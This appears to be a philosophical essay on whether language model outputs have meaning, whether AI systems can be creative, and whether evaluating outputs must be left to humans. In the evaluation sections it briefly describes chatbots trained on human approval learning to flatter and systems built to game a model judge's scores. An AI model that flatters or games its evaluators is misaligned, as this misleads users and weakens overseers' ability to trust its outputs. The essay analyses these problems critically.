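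They then extend the point to every word. Marks on paper have no meaning in themselves, and people could have adopted many different conventions for using them, so a speaker has to intend to follow one set. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. Few speakers think about conventions, so these intentions have to be implicit. Sita has separate concepts of the animal and the sports equipment, and she means the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

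According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has nothing that could play this role. A program cuts the text into tokens, which need not be meaningful units, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The network then learns which tokens tend to occur together, and a network of the same design could learn from proteins or from the brain activity of a fish. They say that if the model has any intentions at all, it intends to predict the next token.

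This is right about the token's number, but at each layer the network combines the token's activations with information from the surrounding words, so "bat" has different activations in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. If an implicit intention is an internal representation that explains what someone says, researchers can look for one, for example by altering the activations to favour the animal and seeing whether the model goes on to write about wings. The experiments with Othello and with variables in short programs found internal states that affected outputs in this way. Those experiments didn't involve words with two meanings, but they make it risky to rule out such states based on a description of how a program cuts up text.

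The first premise has a different weakness. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can settle what an ambiguous sentence means, but it doesn't follow that a sentence means nothing when its producer has no intention. A computer at a railway station may announce that the 10.14 is running late before any staff know, and passengers would be right to call the announcement true or false. If the announcement has meaning only because engineers intended such announcements to describe trains, then the intention need not belong to whatever produces the sentence, and a chatbot's developers have general intentions too.

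Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from chatbots, and they say that readers supply the meaning. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot replies that a bat can, the reader pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the reply and chooses the interpretation that makes it relevant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, and an ant's trail that happened to look like an English sentence could have it too.

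But anyone who relied on ants' trails for information would soon believe many falsehoods, whereas a chatbot's replies about bats are usually correct when read as English. There must be a reason the pretence works so well, and an obvious one is that the model learned the words from people who were using them to talk about bats.

### Meaning from history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) develop this explanation in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine ants that happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke who texts the same sentence to a friend. Luke read it in a very short article and knows nothing else about Peano. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that result. Yet Luke has said something about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because, unlike the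 ants' pattern, it was passed to him through a chain of people that leads back to Peano himself.

Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, who developed it along with Saul Kripke, gave the example of people who cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when that person uses the word. Ordinary speakers rely on experts to know which trees are beeches.

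A model trained on the article about Peano is in much the same position as Luke, since neither has had any contact with Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's isolation from the world is no reason to deny that its words refer. They stop short of saying that the words do refer, which depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. Belonging may require an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but warn against demanding more of models than of children.

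Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke himself required a speaker to intend to use a name as others did. In his example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name then no longer refers to the emperor, because its new user lacks that intention.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch considers two readings of the aardvark example. A speaker may have to intend to use the name as others do, or may only have to lack any intention to use it differently. A system with no intentions automatically meets the second condition. Koch assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and he still concludes that the names in their outputs refer to the usual people. On his account, the design of the training preserves the connection between a name and its bearer, as an intention does in a human speaker, because it leads the model to use names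 as people used them in the training text.

Some of Koch's critics agree that the outputs can be true or false. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the human chain of communication reaches the model, and derives the meaning of the model's outputs from its designers' intentions. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)*, considers the appeal to causal chains "needlessly controversial". The causal account also does not cover words such as "I" and "here", which refer to a different person or place on each occasion, so no history of earlier uses can settle what they refer to. This limitation hardly affects a sentence about batteries and cold weather.

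Much of the disagreement disappears on Pepp's view in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*. She distinguishes the meaning that words get from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them from the meaning they have in the language itself, whatever its users have in mind. Human speech has both kinds, and a model's output has only the second. This fits the driver's case well. If he tests the battery and finds it fully charged, he has found that the chatbot's statement was false, whether or not the chatbot meant it. It would be strange to tell him that the statement had been neither true nor false until he read it.

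### Copies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what they call bibliotechnism, the idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a printing press or a library, that passes on what people have written. On this view, a model's words can have only derived meaning, the kind a photocopy gets from its original. Derived meaning doesn't require anyone to supervise the copying. If a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, the copy is still about Shakespeare.

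Unlike photocopiers, models also write sentences that nobody has written before. To show how a new sentence could have derived meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler machines. One copies single words at random from a large body of text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the machine happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sequence is a fluke and, in their judgement, not really a sentence. Another machine replaces the name in an existing sentence with a different one. Its output might be "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the machine reliably preserved the structure of the original.

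They think language models do something similar with a property they call intelligibility. A model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. The meanings of the words in a new sentence, and whatever connects those words, therefore come from the training text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same weights and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that it must be responding to statistics and not to intelligibility. This objection seems to prove too much. A photocopier would also make the same marks from the same page in either community, but the copies would differ in meaning because a text's history determines which language it is in. Hattiangadi and Schoubye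 accept that photocopies have meaning, so a machine's output can evidently have meaning even though the machine responds only to shapes.

New names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them without revealing who they were. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, joined the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

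Human intentions might still enter in four places, and Lederman and Mahowald find difficulties with each:

- The people who gave feedback during training. But models without such training could probably do the task well enough too.
- The model's creators. But if one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
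- The user who wrote the prompt. But a program that generated prompts at random might produce this one by chance, and "Marion Starlight" would apparently still refer to Robespierre.
- The reader. They consider this the most promising option, but a reader can understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand just as easily as one that a person wrote there.

They suggest it is simpler to say that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. By the interpretationist's standard, this is evidence that the model has intentions. The strength of that evidence depends on one's confidence in interpretationism. Suppose someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. If it is true, the case of the new name raises the probability that models have intentions from 0.5 to 0.8, and if it is false, that probability stays at 0.05. Overall, the probability rises from about 0.19 to about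 0.28. These invented numbers show how the example can support the conclusion without making it likely.

The model also may not have settled on anyone. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just sat on the same committee and died on the same day. A researcher could repeatedly return to the point just after the model introduced the name Marion Starlight and ask who that was. If the answer were always Robespierre, attributing an intention to the model would help predict its answers. If it were sometimes Saint-Just, the model may have been writing a description that would fit somebody, without having settled on a particular person.

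### Texts that invite interpretation

Semiotics, the study of signs, offers a way to discuss language models' outputs without deciding whether a mind produced them. Picca (2025), in *Not Minds, but Signs*, describes the models as "semiotic machines" that recombine signs, which people then interpret. He compares their outputs to what the Italian writer Umberto Eco called an open work, such as Luciano Berio's flute piece *Sequenza I*, whose score leaves some decisions to the performer. If a user asks a model to explain Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence to teenagers as a stand-up comedian would, the result depends on the prompt, the model and the reader.

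The comparison suits comedy and poetry better than diagnosis. The sentence about the battery has one sensible interpretation, and the driver needs to know whether it is true.

In a later paper, Picca (2025), in *The Semiotic Channel Principle*, proposes to measure how far readers agree. He calls this decipherability:

D = H(Int) − H(Int | M)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, M for the message and Int for the interpretation a reader gives it. Suppose a chatbot writes equally often about the two kinds of bat. Before a message is seen, both interpretations are equally likely, so H(Int) is 1 bit. If nine readers in ten interpret each message the same way, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and D is about 0.53. If every message divides its readers equally, D is zero. Picca expects D to rise and then fall as a model's output becomes more complex, but he has not yet tested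 this.

The calculation would be the same if a person had written the messages. It shows whether readers converge on an interpretation, but not whether anyone meant it or, as Picca points out, whether it is true.

### Novelty, surprise and value

Someone can write a meaningful text and intend every word without being creative, as with most shopping lists. A standard definition of creativity requires originality and effectiveness. The philosopher Margaret Boden's well-known version requires an idea or artefact to be new, surprising and valuable. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) notes that patent law has similar requirements. An invention must be new, useful and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field.

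AlphaGo's move 37, from its second game against Lee Sedol, is a good test of these criteria. Novelty is easy to achieve in Go, because by the 37th move a game has usually reached a position that nobody has played before, so almost any move there is new. Surprise is harder. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play the move at about one in 10,000. One can express this in bits as

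−log₂(1/10,000) ≈ 13.3,

which makes the move slightly more surprising than 13 heads in a row. But a pointless move in a corner might be just as improbable. Move 37 was also valuable, because it helped AlphaGo win.

Something has to determine whether an output is valuable. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so no critic has to approve of the move. Poetry has no such rules, so someone or something has to judge whether a poem is worth reading. Whether that judge must be a person is a separate question.

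Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within a conceptual space, roughly the rules and habits that determine what is possible in a field. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can think of things they could not have thought of before. The invention of non-Euclidean geometry is an example.

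Whether Move 37 was exploratory depends on how one defines the space. If the space is everything the rules of Go allow, the move looks exploratory, because AlphaGo stayed within those rules. Magnani calls AlphaGo's strategies locked for the same reason. But if the space is what strong players considered good Go, the move helped to change it by going against their principles about where stones belong early in the game.

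Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that AI agents already produce combinational and exploratory results, but they deny that the agents approach transformational creativity. They distinguish interpolating between the examples one has seen, extrapolating beyond them, and what they call hyperpolation. Someone who has seen only points on a line extrapolates by imagining a point further along it, and hyperpolates by imagining a point off the line. They cite a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 derived by finding a pattern in simpler expressions as an example of extrapolation. In their view, an agent can't go further because it draws its words from a probabilistic model of existing human language. Even when it makes a new tool, it has to describe the tool with words drawn from that model.

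This argument seems weak, because the mathematicians who invented non-Euclidean geometry also wrote about it in existing languages. A model of how people use words need not be limited to what people have already thought. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns, and training on checkable answers can have this effect.

Franceschelli and Musolesi have a stronger case when they say that no transformational result had yet appeared. They are looking for something like an unprecedented artistic style or a new way of programming, and they doubt that any standard test could detect one in advance. They wrote in April 2026, before that autumn's mathematical results, but those results aren't clearly transformational. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned something many researchers had assumed, but it answered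 an existing question as people had posed it. Cogentic's use of flows on spaces of lattices to study class groups was an unusual combination of existing theories.

### Whether the process matters

Suppose two people produce the same good poem, one by writing it and the other by drawing words from a hat. The two texts are equally new, surprising and valuable, but most of us would call only the writer creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi therefore also consider what they call ontological creativity. It depends on how someone makes a thing, the maker's relationship with a wider culture, and the kind of person the maker is. They point out that nature makes beautiful shells without being creative in this sense.

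Franceschelli and Musolesi find that agents have made some progress toward creativity. An agent can generate several solutions, evaluate them and keep working until one succeeds, which resembles psychologists' descriptions of creative work. It can also respond to other agents and to a changing environment. But the researchers say that agents still lack an interest in the task for its own sake, learning that carries over from one piece of work to the next, and intentions and a personality of their own. They connect all of these with a lack of consciousness.

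AlphaGo considered many continuations, estimated how likely each was to lead to a win, and chose accordingly. Unlike drawing a poem from a hat, this process gave reason to expect more good results, and AlphaGo did go on to win the match. If process matters because it shows that a success was no accident, AlphaGo meets the requirement. But it presumably had no interest in Go, and it didn't learn from one game to the next during the match.

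Creativity probably does not require all of this. Michelangelo painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling because the Pope commissioned it, and he complained about the work in verse. Intrinsic interest may well make people more creative, as psychologists have found, but that does not make it part of what creativity is. Learning from one's own work seems necessary for a creative career but not for a single creative act.

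Intention matters more in some arts than in others. A reader who is moved by a poem about the death of the poet's child may feel cheated on learning that a language model wrote it, while nobody would feel cheated in the same way by AlphaGo's move 37. The poem's words still mean the same thing and may be just as well chosen, but the reader had also taken them as an expression of a real person's grief.

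Ada Lovelace made the best-known objection to creative machines in 1843. She wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never completed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. He expected critics to attribute the surprise to his own creativity, and answered that they could say the same when a person or a book surprises us. He also asked how anyone could be sure that their original work had not grown from what their teachers had taught them.

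Surprise alone is a weak reply to Lovelace's objection, since people are often surprised by their own mistakes in arithmetic. Turing's remark about teaching is a better reply because it applies to machines that learn. Nobody at Google DeepMind knew how to order AlphaGo to play move 37, so the objection fails if taken literally. It still stands if it means that the program had no purpose of its own in playing.

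### Impelled or inclined

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* argues that this debate confuses creativity with productivity, which is the ability to form new structures from a given set of elements. Language models are extremely productive. The paper takes its idea of creativity from Descartes and Noam Chomsky, who meant the ordinary use of language. People can say an unlimited number of things, and their surroundings don't determine what they say, yet what they say suits the situation. In this tradition, machines are impelled to act, while people are often only inclined to.

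Chomsky criticized the psychologist B. F. Skinner for trying to explain speech as a response to stimuli. In front of the same painting, one person might say "Dutch" and another might say that it clashes with the wallpaper. We can find a stimulus for each remark only after hearing it, and by then the stimulus explains nothing. The paper contends that language models don't present this difficulty, because a model produces an output whenever it receives an input and otherwise produces nothing, so the input is plainly the cause.

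On this view, even the refutation of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances shows only productivity. The same is true of what agents do, because a person's request or some other signal triggers all of it. The paper discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had more than 120,000 posts within days. Some of its agents discussed forming a union, and others founded a religion. But people had to register the agents and direct them to post, and a timer regularly prompted them to take part. Starting an agent at random wouldn't be enough to make it creative, because its behaviour would also have to be appropriate.

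The contrast is less clear than the paper suggests. A prompt explains why a model replies at all, but Chomsky's question was why a speaker says one thing and not another. A model shown the same painting several times may mention the Dutch style once and the wallpaper the next time. The prompt doesn't explain that difference any better than the painting explains what people say. It is also hard to compare how people and models behave without input, because a person who is awake always has some. People can start a conversation for no obvious reason, but the reasons may just be hard to trace.

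The paper grants that science might one day explain ordinary speech. People would then presumably be impelled as well, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody had ever been creative. By the same definition, a dull remark about the weather can be creative, while move 37 can't be, because the program had to respond to Lee's last move. The argument may identify an important difference in freedom between people and current models, but it has little to do with whether a poem or a proof is original.

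### What tests of creativity measure

Psychologists often test creativity by asking people to think of unusual uses for a brick or to list nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Researchers can give the same tests to language models. To score a list of nouns, a program estimates how far apart each pair is in meaning, based on how people use the words, and averages the distances. The average might be 0.30 for "cat", "dog" and "wolf", and 0.90 for "cat", "volcano" and "mortgage".

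Such a score measures how widely someone's associations range, which may help with creative work, but it doesn't measure value. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably score very well, though it couldn't write a poem. A model that scores higher than most people has therefore shown only that it can produce distant associations on request, which is much less than Boden's definition requires.

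*TasteVal*, which compared how well models and experts choose experiments, has the opposite limitation. It measured the value of the results and gave no credit for novelty, so a sensible but conventional choice could score as well as a brilliant one. The investors who preferred a model's business plans to entrepreneurs' plans were also judging value, or at least apparent value.

Comparisons between people and models also depend on who wrote the prompt. Franceschelli and Musolesi report a strong correlation between the creativity of prompts and that of outputs, and say that without a specific and original prompt the output tends to be bland. If researchers spend a week refining the model's instructions and give the human participants one sentence, the result partly reflects the researchers' contribution. Judging answers one at a time can also hide repetition. If a chatbot gives a thousand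 people much the same unusual story, each of them may find it original because they haven't seen the others.

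## The arguments that the evaluator must be human

Many philosophers and scientists would say that a human must judge whether a poem is worth reading or a diagnosis is sound. They may mean that humans do this now, that evaluation is by definition something humans do, or that humans should keep the decision. Five arguments are common, and they don't all support the same claim.

### Access to the truth

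The most familiar argument starts from how a language model produces text:

1. To judge whether an output is adequate, an evaluator has to compare it with the facts.
2. A language model only compares text with other text.
3. So a language model cannot judge adequacy, and a person has to.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give a strong version of the argument. They describe a language model's writing as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry probabilities. Settings such as temperature change how widely the walk wanders, but none favours true sentences over false ones. A false answer comes from the same process as a true one, and a larger model only estimates likelihood more accurately. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, compare the models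 to the fast, intuitive thinking that Daniel Kahneman called System 1. They conclude that human reason has to govern what the models produce, as it should govern human intuition.

A system can be useful even if its true and false answers come from the same process. A thermometer gives its right and wrong readings by the same process, and it is useful because the readings depend on the temperature. The important question is whether a system's outputs depend on the facts in a similar way.

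The best reply is that engineers can arrange for facts to change a model's output. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, assesses what he calls an arrangement, which is a language model together with whatever records, tools, sensors, checkers or human reviewers are available for the task. If the model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the fault, a fact about the program has changed the output. A measurement or a proof checker's rejection can do the same. Some critics object that a chatbot is indifferent to the truth, and Reynolds's remedy is to give facts a route to the output rather than to improve the chatbot's attitude.

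Reynolds lists five features that an arrangement needs in order to correct a new mistake. Suppose that a chatbot has blamed the battery, and that an engineer has connected it to the car's electronics:

- Target access: the battery's actual voltage reaches the system.
- Detectability: the system has a standard to compare it with, such as the voltage of a fully charged battery.
- Independence: the reading doesn't simply repeat the model's guess.
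- Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to show what to change.
- Effective uptake: the system can then improve its answer in time to be useful.

A tool may be present without supplying these. Reynolds calls a search "decorative" if, for example, it returns an out-of-date page or a passage that merely resembles the answer. People can also fail, as in his example where a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted and everyone ignores the alert.

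Quattrociocchi and colleagues think adding tools makes a system more convincing but no more knowledgeable. But they accept that outputs can be grounded when external mechanisms constrain them, which is all a check on adequacy requires. Floridi and colleagues likewise accept that verification software could do the checking.

Even without tools, a model can detect some mistakes by looking for inconsistencies. *Moving LLM evaluation forward* (2025) cites evidence that sampling several lines of reasoning and combining their answers often makes a model more accurate, so consistency is some evidence of truth. But it is limited evidence, because a model that has learned a falsehood from its training text may repeat it every time.

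The argument's second premise is therefore true only of a model working alone. Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person who can't examine the car is in no better position than the chatbot. The argument does support involving a person who can observe something the system can't, such as a nurse who notices that a patient has gone pale.

### Borrowed standards

A second argument concerns where a model's idea of a good answer came from:

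1. A language model learned what counts as a good answer from human judgements.
2. Whoever supplies the standard is the real evaluator.
3. So when a model grades an output, people are evaluating it at one remove.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) explains why developers use human judgements. People write texts to meet some need, but a model has access to the texts but not the needs, so developers also train it to produce output that human annotators prefer.

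In a common form of this preference training, annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, converts the scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

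Here e is about 2.718, and only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose answer A tells the driver to check the headlights before buying a battery, while answer B just says the battery is flat. If both score 0, the formula predicts that half of the annotators will choose A. If 70 out of 100 choose A, training moves the scores apart until the prediction is 70%, which happens when A's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B's.

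An algorithm then adjusts the language model to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the adjustment works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × e^(r/β)

where p₀ is the original probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write A or B and wrote nothing else. At β = 1 the new model writes A 70% of the time, matching the annotators. At β = 0.5 it writes A about 84% of the time, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. A divided group of annotators can thus produce a model that almost always gives the same answer.

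Neither formula contains anything about the battery. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer a confident falsehood to a cautious truth, the falsehood gets the higher score. Reynolds describes chatbot flattery this way, as accurate tracking of the wrong target. He contrasts rewards based on people's approval with rewards from unit tests or proof checkers, which depend on a criterion other than approval. The first premise is therefore only partly true of models trained with both, although people also chose the tests.

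The second premise is weaker, because people learn their standards from others too. A junior doctor learns to read X-rays from the verdicts of senior colleagues, but when she finds a fracture a year later, she is making the diagnosis herself. How she learned the standard doesn't determine whether she applies it competently. One could test that by giving her new X-rays, including some that her teachers had misread, and could test a model judge in the same way. The doctor still has an advantage, since she may later see how her patients fare and revise what she was taught, while a model's weights stay fixed until its developers train it again.

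Treating human output as the standard can also make it impossible for a machine to improve on people. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a model's response to a query h as sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if everything in the model's output also belongs to the human output for that query. The paper says openly that this is a check against a human benchmark and not against external truth, and as a simplification in a formal analysis it is reasonable. As a definition of a good answer it would be a poor one. In September 2026 no person would have answered a request for a faster 3-SAT algorithm with the one that Claude found the next month, so the correct answer would have been unsound.

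The argument accurately describes the history of current models, whose standards came largely from people. But it gives no reason to think that evaluation has to come from people, or that people should keep doing it.

### Nothing at stake

Some critics think that a machine could detect every error and still not evaluate anything:

1. To evaluate an output is to take it as a success or a failure.
2. Only a being for whom things can go well or badly can take something as a failure.
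3. Nothing goes well or badly for a language model.
4. So a language model cannot evaluate.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that a person's mistakes can damage relationships and livelihoods, whereas a model's errors "carry no internal repercussions". Krzanowski (2025) says in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that understanding requires beliefs that "can be correct or incorrect for the system itself". The third premise is close to Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that nothing matters to a model the way sugar matters to a bacterium.

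The best reply is that the argument confuses caring about an error with detecting it. A proof checker has no stake in whether a proof succeeds, yet it correctly rejects an invalid step. We often choose evaluators partly because they have no stake in the result. Examiners mark anonymous scripts, and a judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear its case.

A defender could distinguish a stake in the outcome from a stake in judging well. A judge with no financial stake in a case still cares about justice and her reputation, so she rereads a document that doesn't seem right. That is a benefit of caring, but a program that rereads every document provides it too. Caring would be necessary only if an evaluator who didn't care could not detect some errors. That may be true of cruelty in a letter or false comfort in a eulogy, though even there a model could learn which passages people find hurtful.

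Krzanowski supports his view with the example of a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The example suggests, as he intends, that being conscious and having a goal are not enough for understanding. It doesn't support the argument about stakes, because the copyist is a living person with a great deal at stake but can't tell whether the inscription is true without knowing Egyptian. The copyist can still compare the copy with the original and notice a missing stroke, so a person can evaluate a text by one standard while being unable to apply another.

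*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) goes further and says that, strictly speaking, language models cannot make mistakes, because they output exactly what their architecture and data dictate. But a bathroom scale with a bent spring also shows exactly what its parts dictate, and the weight it shows is wrong. The scale isn't to blame, and perhaps a model never is either, but an output can be false whether or not anyone is to blame for it.

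Of the five arguments, this one most directly supports a claim about what evaluation is. Someone who accepts its first two premises can say that a machine only checks, and that a person evaluates when she takes the result as a failure. This may be a sensible way to use the word "evaluate", but it doesn't change how accurate the machine's checks are, so it gives no reason for a person to do the checking.

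### Who judges the judge?

If a model judge can be wrong, something has to check it, which leads to a regress:

1. Nobody should rely on a judge that nobody has checked.
2. If the checker is a machine, it needs checking too.
3. The series has to end, and only a person can end it.

Engineers have already built systems in which language models assess the scores and explanations that other judges produced. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys these "judges of judges". In one method, a single model writes answers, judges them, judges its own judgements, and is then trained on the results to judge better. A model with a mistaken idea of a good answer may apply it in all three roles. The survey lists shared biases among the remaining problems.

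A related difficulty arises when developers build systems to satisfy a particular judge. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (2026) discusses competitions in which a model judge scores search systems. A competitor can put a similar judge inside its own system and submit the answers that judge scores highest. The computer scientist Laura Dietz notes that this can improve the answers, as human assessors have confirmed. But earlier tests of the competition's judge covered only systems without a built-in judge, so they no longer show that its scores are reliable. The proposed solution is to have people assess some of the entries in each round.

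The regress applies equally to human judges, who also make mistakes and need checking. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people's scores for comprehensiveness agreed barely more than they would by chance. Three model judges agreed with one another more, but their scores tracked the people's average only weakly. A verdict from either group would still need checking. Developers can also train systems to please human annotators, as when a chatbot learns to flatter, and human approval is then no longer an independent test.

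*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls it "precarious" to treat human judgement as the gold standard, and introduces a way to test model judges without human labels. For example, one can check whether a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Such tests reveal incoherence, but a judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass this one.

Whether a checker makes different mistakes from the thing it checks seems to matter more than whether it is human. Suppose there are 100 wrong answers and one checker misses 20 of them. If a second checker also misses a fifth of errors, but independently, only about 4 will get past both. If it misses the same errors as the first, all 20 will. Human judges are valuable when their mistakes differ from a model's, and a thermometer or a proof checker can be valuable for the same reason.

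Reynolds describes how a series of checks can end without a final judge. Doctors' knowledge of fever came from people feeling hot, thermometers, standards for calibrating them, and estimates of normal body temperature, each of which helped correct the others. If an inspector thinks a platform looks level and an instrument indicates that it slopes, neither is automatically right. Which to trust depends on how reliable each has been and whether other evidence supports it. Human judgement is one of these sources, which is a good reason to recommend using it, but it has no special status as the final check.

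Somebody may still have to decide when a result has been checked enough. That decision depends on what the result is for and who will be harmed if it is wrong.

### Purpose and responsibility

The fifth argument gives people a role that doesn't depend on their being accurate:

1. Whether an output is adequate depends on its purpose.
2. People set the purposes.
3. Someone must answer for accepting an output, and a machine cannot.
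4. So a person must decide whether to accept it.

To illustrate the first premise, suppose a system is 80% sure that a part is faulty, and that replacing a faulty part saves $100. If replacing a sound one wastes $50, acting on the diagnosis gains 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $50 = $70 on average. If the mistake would cost $1,000, acting loses $120 on average. The probability is the same in both cases, but whether it is high enough to act on depends on what people stand to gain or lose.

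Scientific publishers have written the third premise into their rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations in January. The section tells authors not to list AI as an author and makes people "ultimately responsible" for checking anything they produce with its help. Its stated reason is that AI can write authoritative-sounding text that is wrong, incomplete or biased. This reason would be weaker if AI made fewer errors than people.

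The 2026 rules of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, would require a human author "for accountability" even if a language model produced an entire piece of research. This reason doesn't depend on error rates. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, authors must disclose whether they used AI to propose hypotheses or interpret results, and a substantial falsehood written by a model counts as the authors' own violation. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defends the same position philosophically, arguing that such systems can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible, and that the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the research.

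Holding someone responsible also requires a way to penalize them. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that another large machine-learning conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because the reviewers who submitted them had broken rules on language model use that they had agreed to follow. A model has no papers to lose, so having something at stake may matter more for accountability than for detecting errors.

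The best reply to the argument is that having final authority over goals doesn't make people better at judging whether something meets them. A garage owner can decide that her new software must never lose a booking, but an automated test is probably better than she is at finding out whether it loses any. If she overrules the test because the program looks fine to her, she can still be wrong, even though the requirement was hers to set.

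A person can also be responsible for a result without having evaluated it. The director of a hospital laboratory is responsible for thousands of blood tests that no person has examined individually. She must be able to explain why she chose the equipment and how her staff check it. An organisation can be responsible too, and *AI Narrative Breakdown* says that complaints about a model's falsehoods should go to the company that operates it.

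A rule that a person must sign may therefore produce a signature without any judgement. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* tries to prevent this by requiring reviewers who use a language model for any part of a review to also submit an assessment they wrote themselves. The organisers may act if the two differ substantially. Reviewers who have signed *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers that appear to consist mostly of AI-generated prose, because they can no longer assume that the authors chose the claims and would defend them.

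This is the strongest argument for the recommendation that people continue to decide whether to accept a result, but it does not establish how much of the checking they should do themselves.

### Measurement and understanding

Evaluation can be a form of measurement or a form of understanding, a distinction that Mitts drew in 2026. When someone wants a measurement, such as whether a program passes its tests, it doesn't matter who or what supplies the verdict as long as it is accurate. When someone wants understanding, the evaluator has to see why the output is good or bad. The five arguments apply differently to different tasks:

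| Task | What the evaluation should provide | Arguments that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the steps of a proof | Measurement | Purpose, in choosing which theorem to prove |
| Diagnosing a car from a written description | Measurement | Access to the truth, until someone or something examines the car |
| Deciding which of two replies people will find more helpful | Measurement of people's reactions | Borrowed standards and the regress |
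| Refereeing a philosophy paper | Understanding and some measurement | Purpose and responsibility; perhaps having something at stake |
| Deciding whether to operate on a patient | Measurement of the risks, and understanding of what the patient wants | Purpose and responsibility; access to the truth |

Borrowed standards matter most for helpfulness because people's reactions are what the judge is trying to predict. A model judge that consistently disagreed with the people concerned would be wrong by definition. But a model judge could predict a large group's reactions better than any one member could, so even for helpfulness the best evaluator need not be a person.

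In the work on class groups, measurement was separate from understanding, since Pagano had a finished proof before he understood its main idea. Running a second proof checker after Lean would have made the result more certain without helping him understand why it was true.

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS 2026) forbids referees to use AI in formulating their reports, partly for reasons of confidentiality. The policy also rests on a view of philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons", whose aim is to cultivate understanding and not merely to generate truths. On that view, even a perfectly accurate machine referee would leave out something the journal exists to provide. The editors describe the policy as precautionary and expect to change it as AI and opinion in the discipline develop.

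If the aim is for a particular person to understand, handing the evaluation to another human would defeat that aim too. A student who has to find the flaw in an argument learns little when a professor finds it for her. The "must" is strong in this case because the student has to do the work herself, even though she may be the least reliable evaluator available. This requirement doesn't depend on machines lacking an ability that people have.

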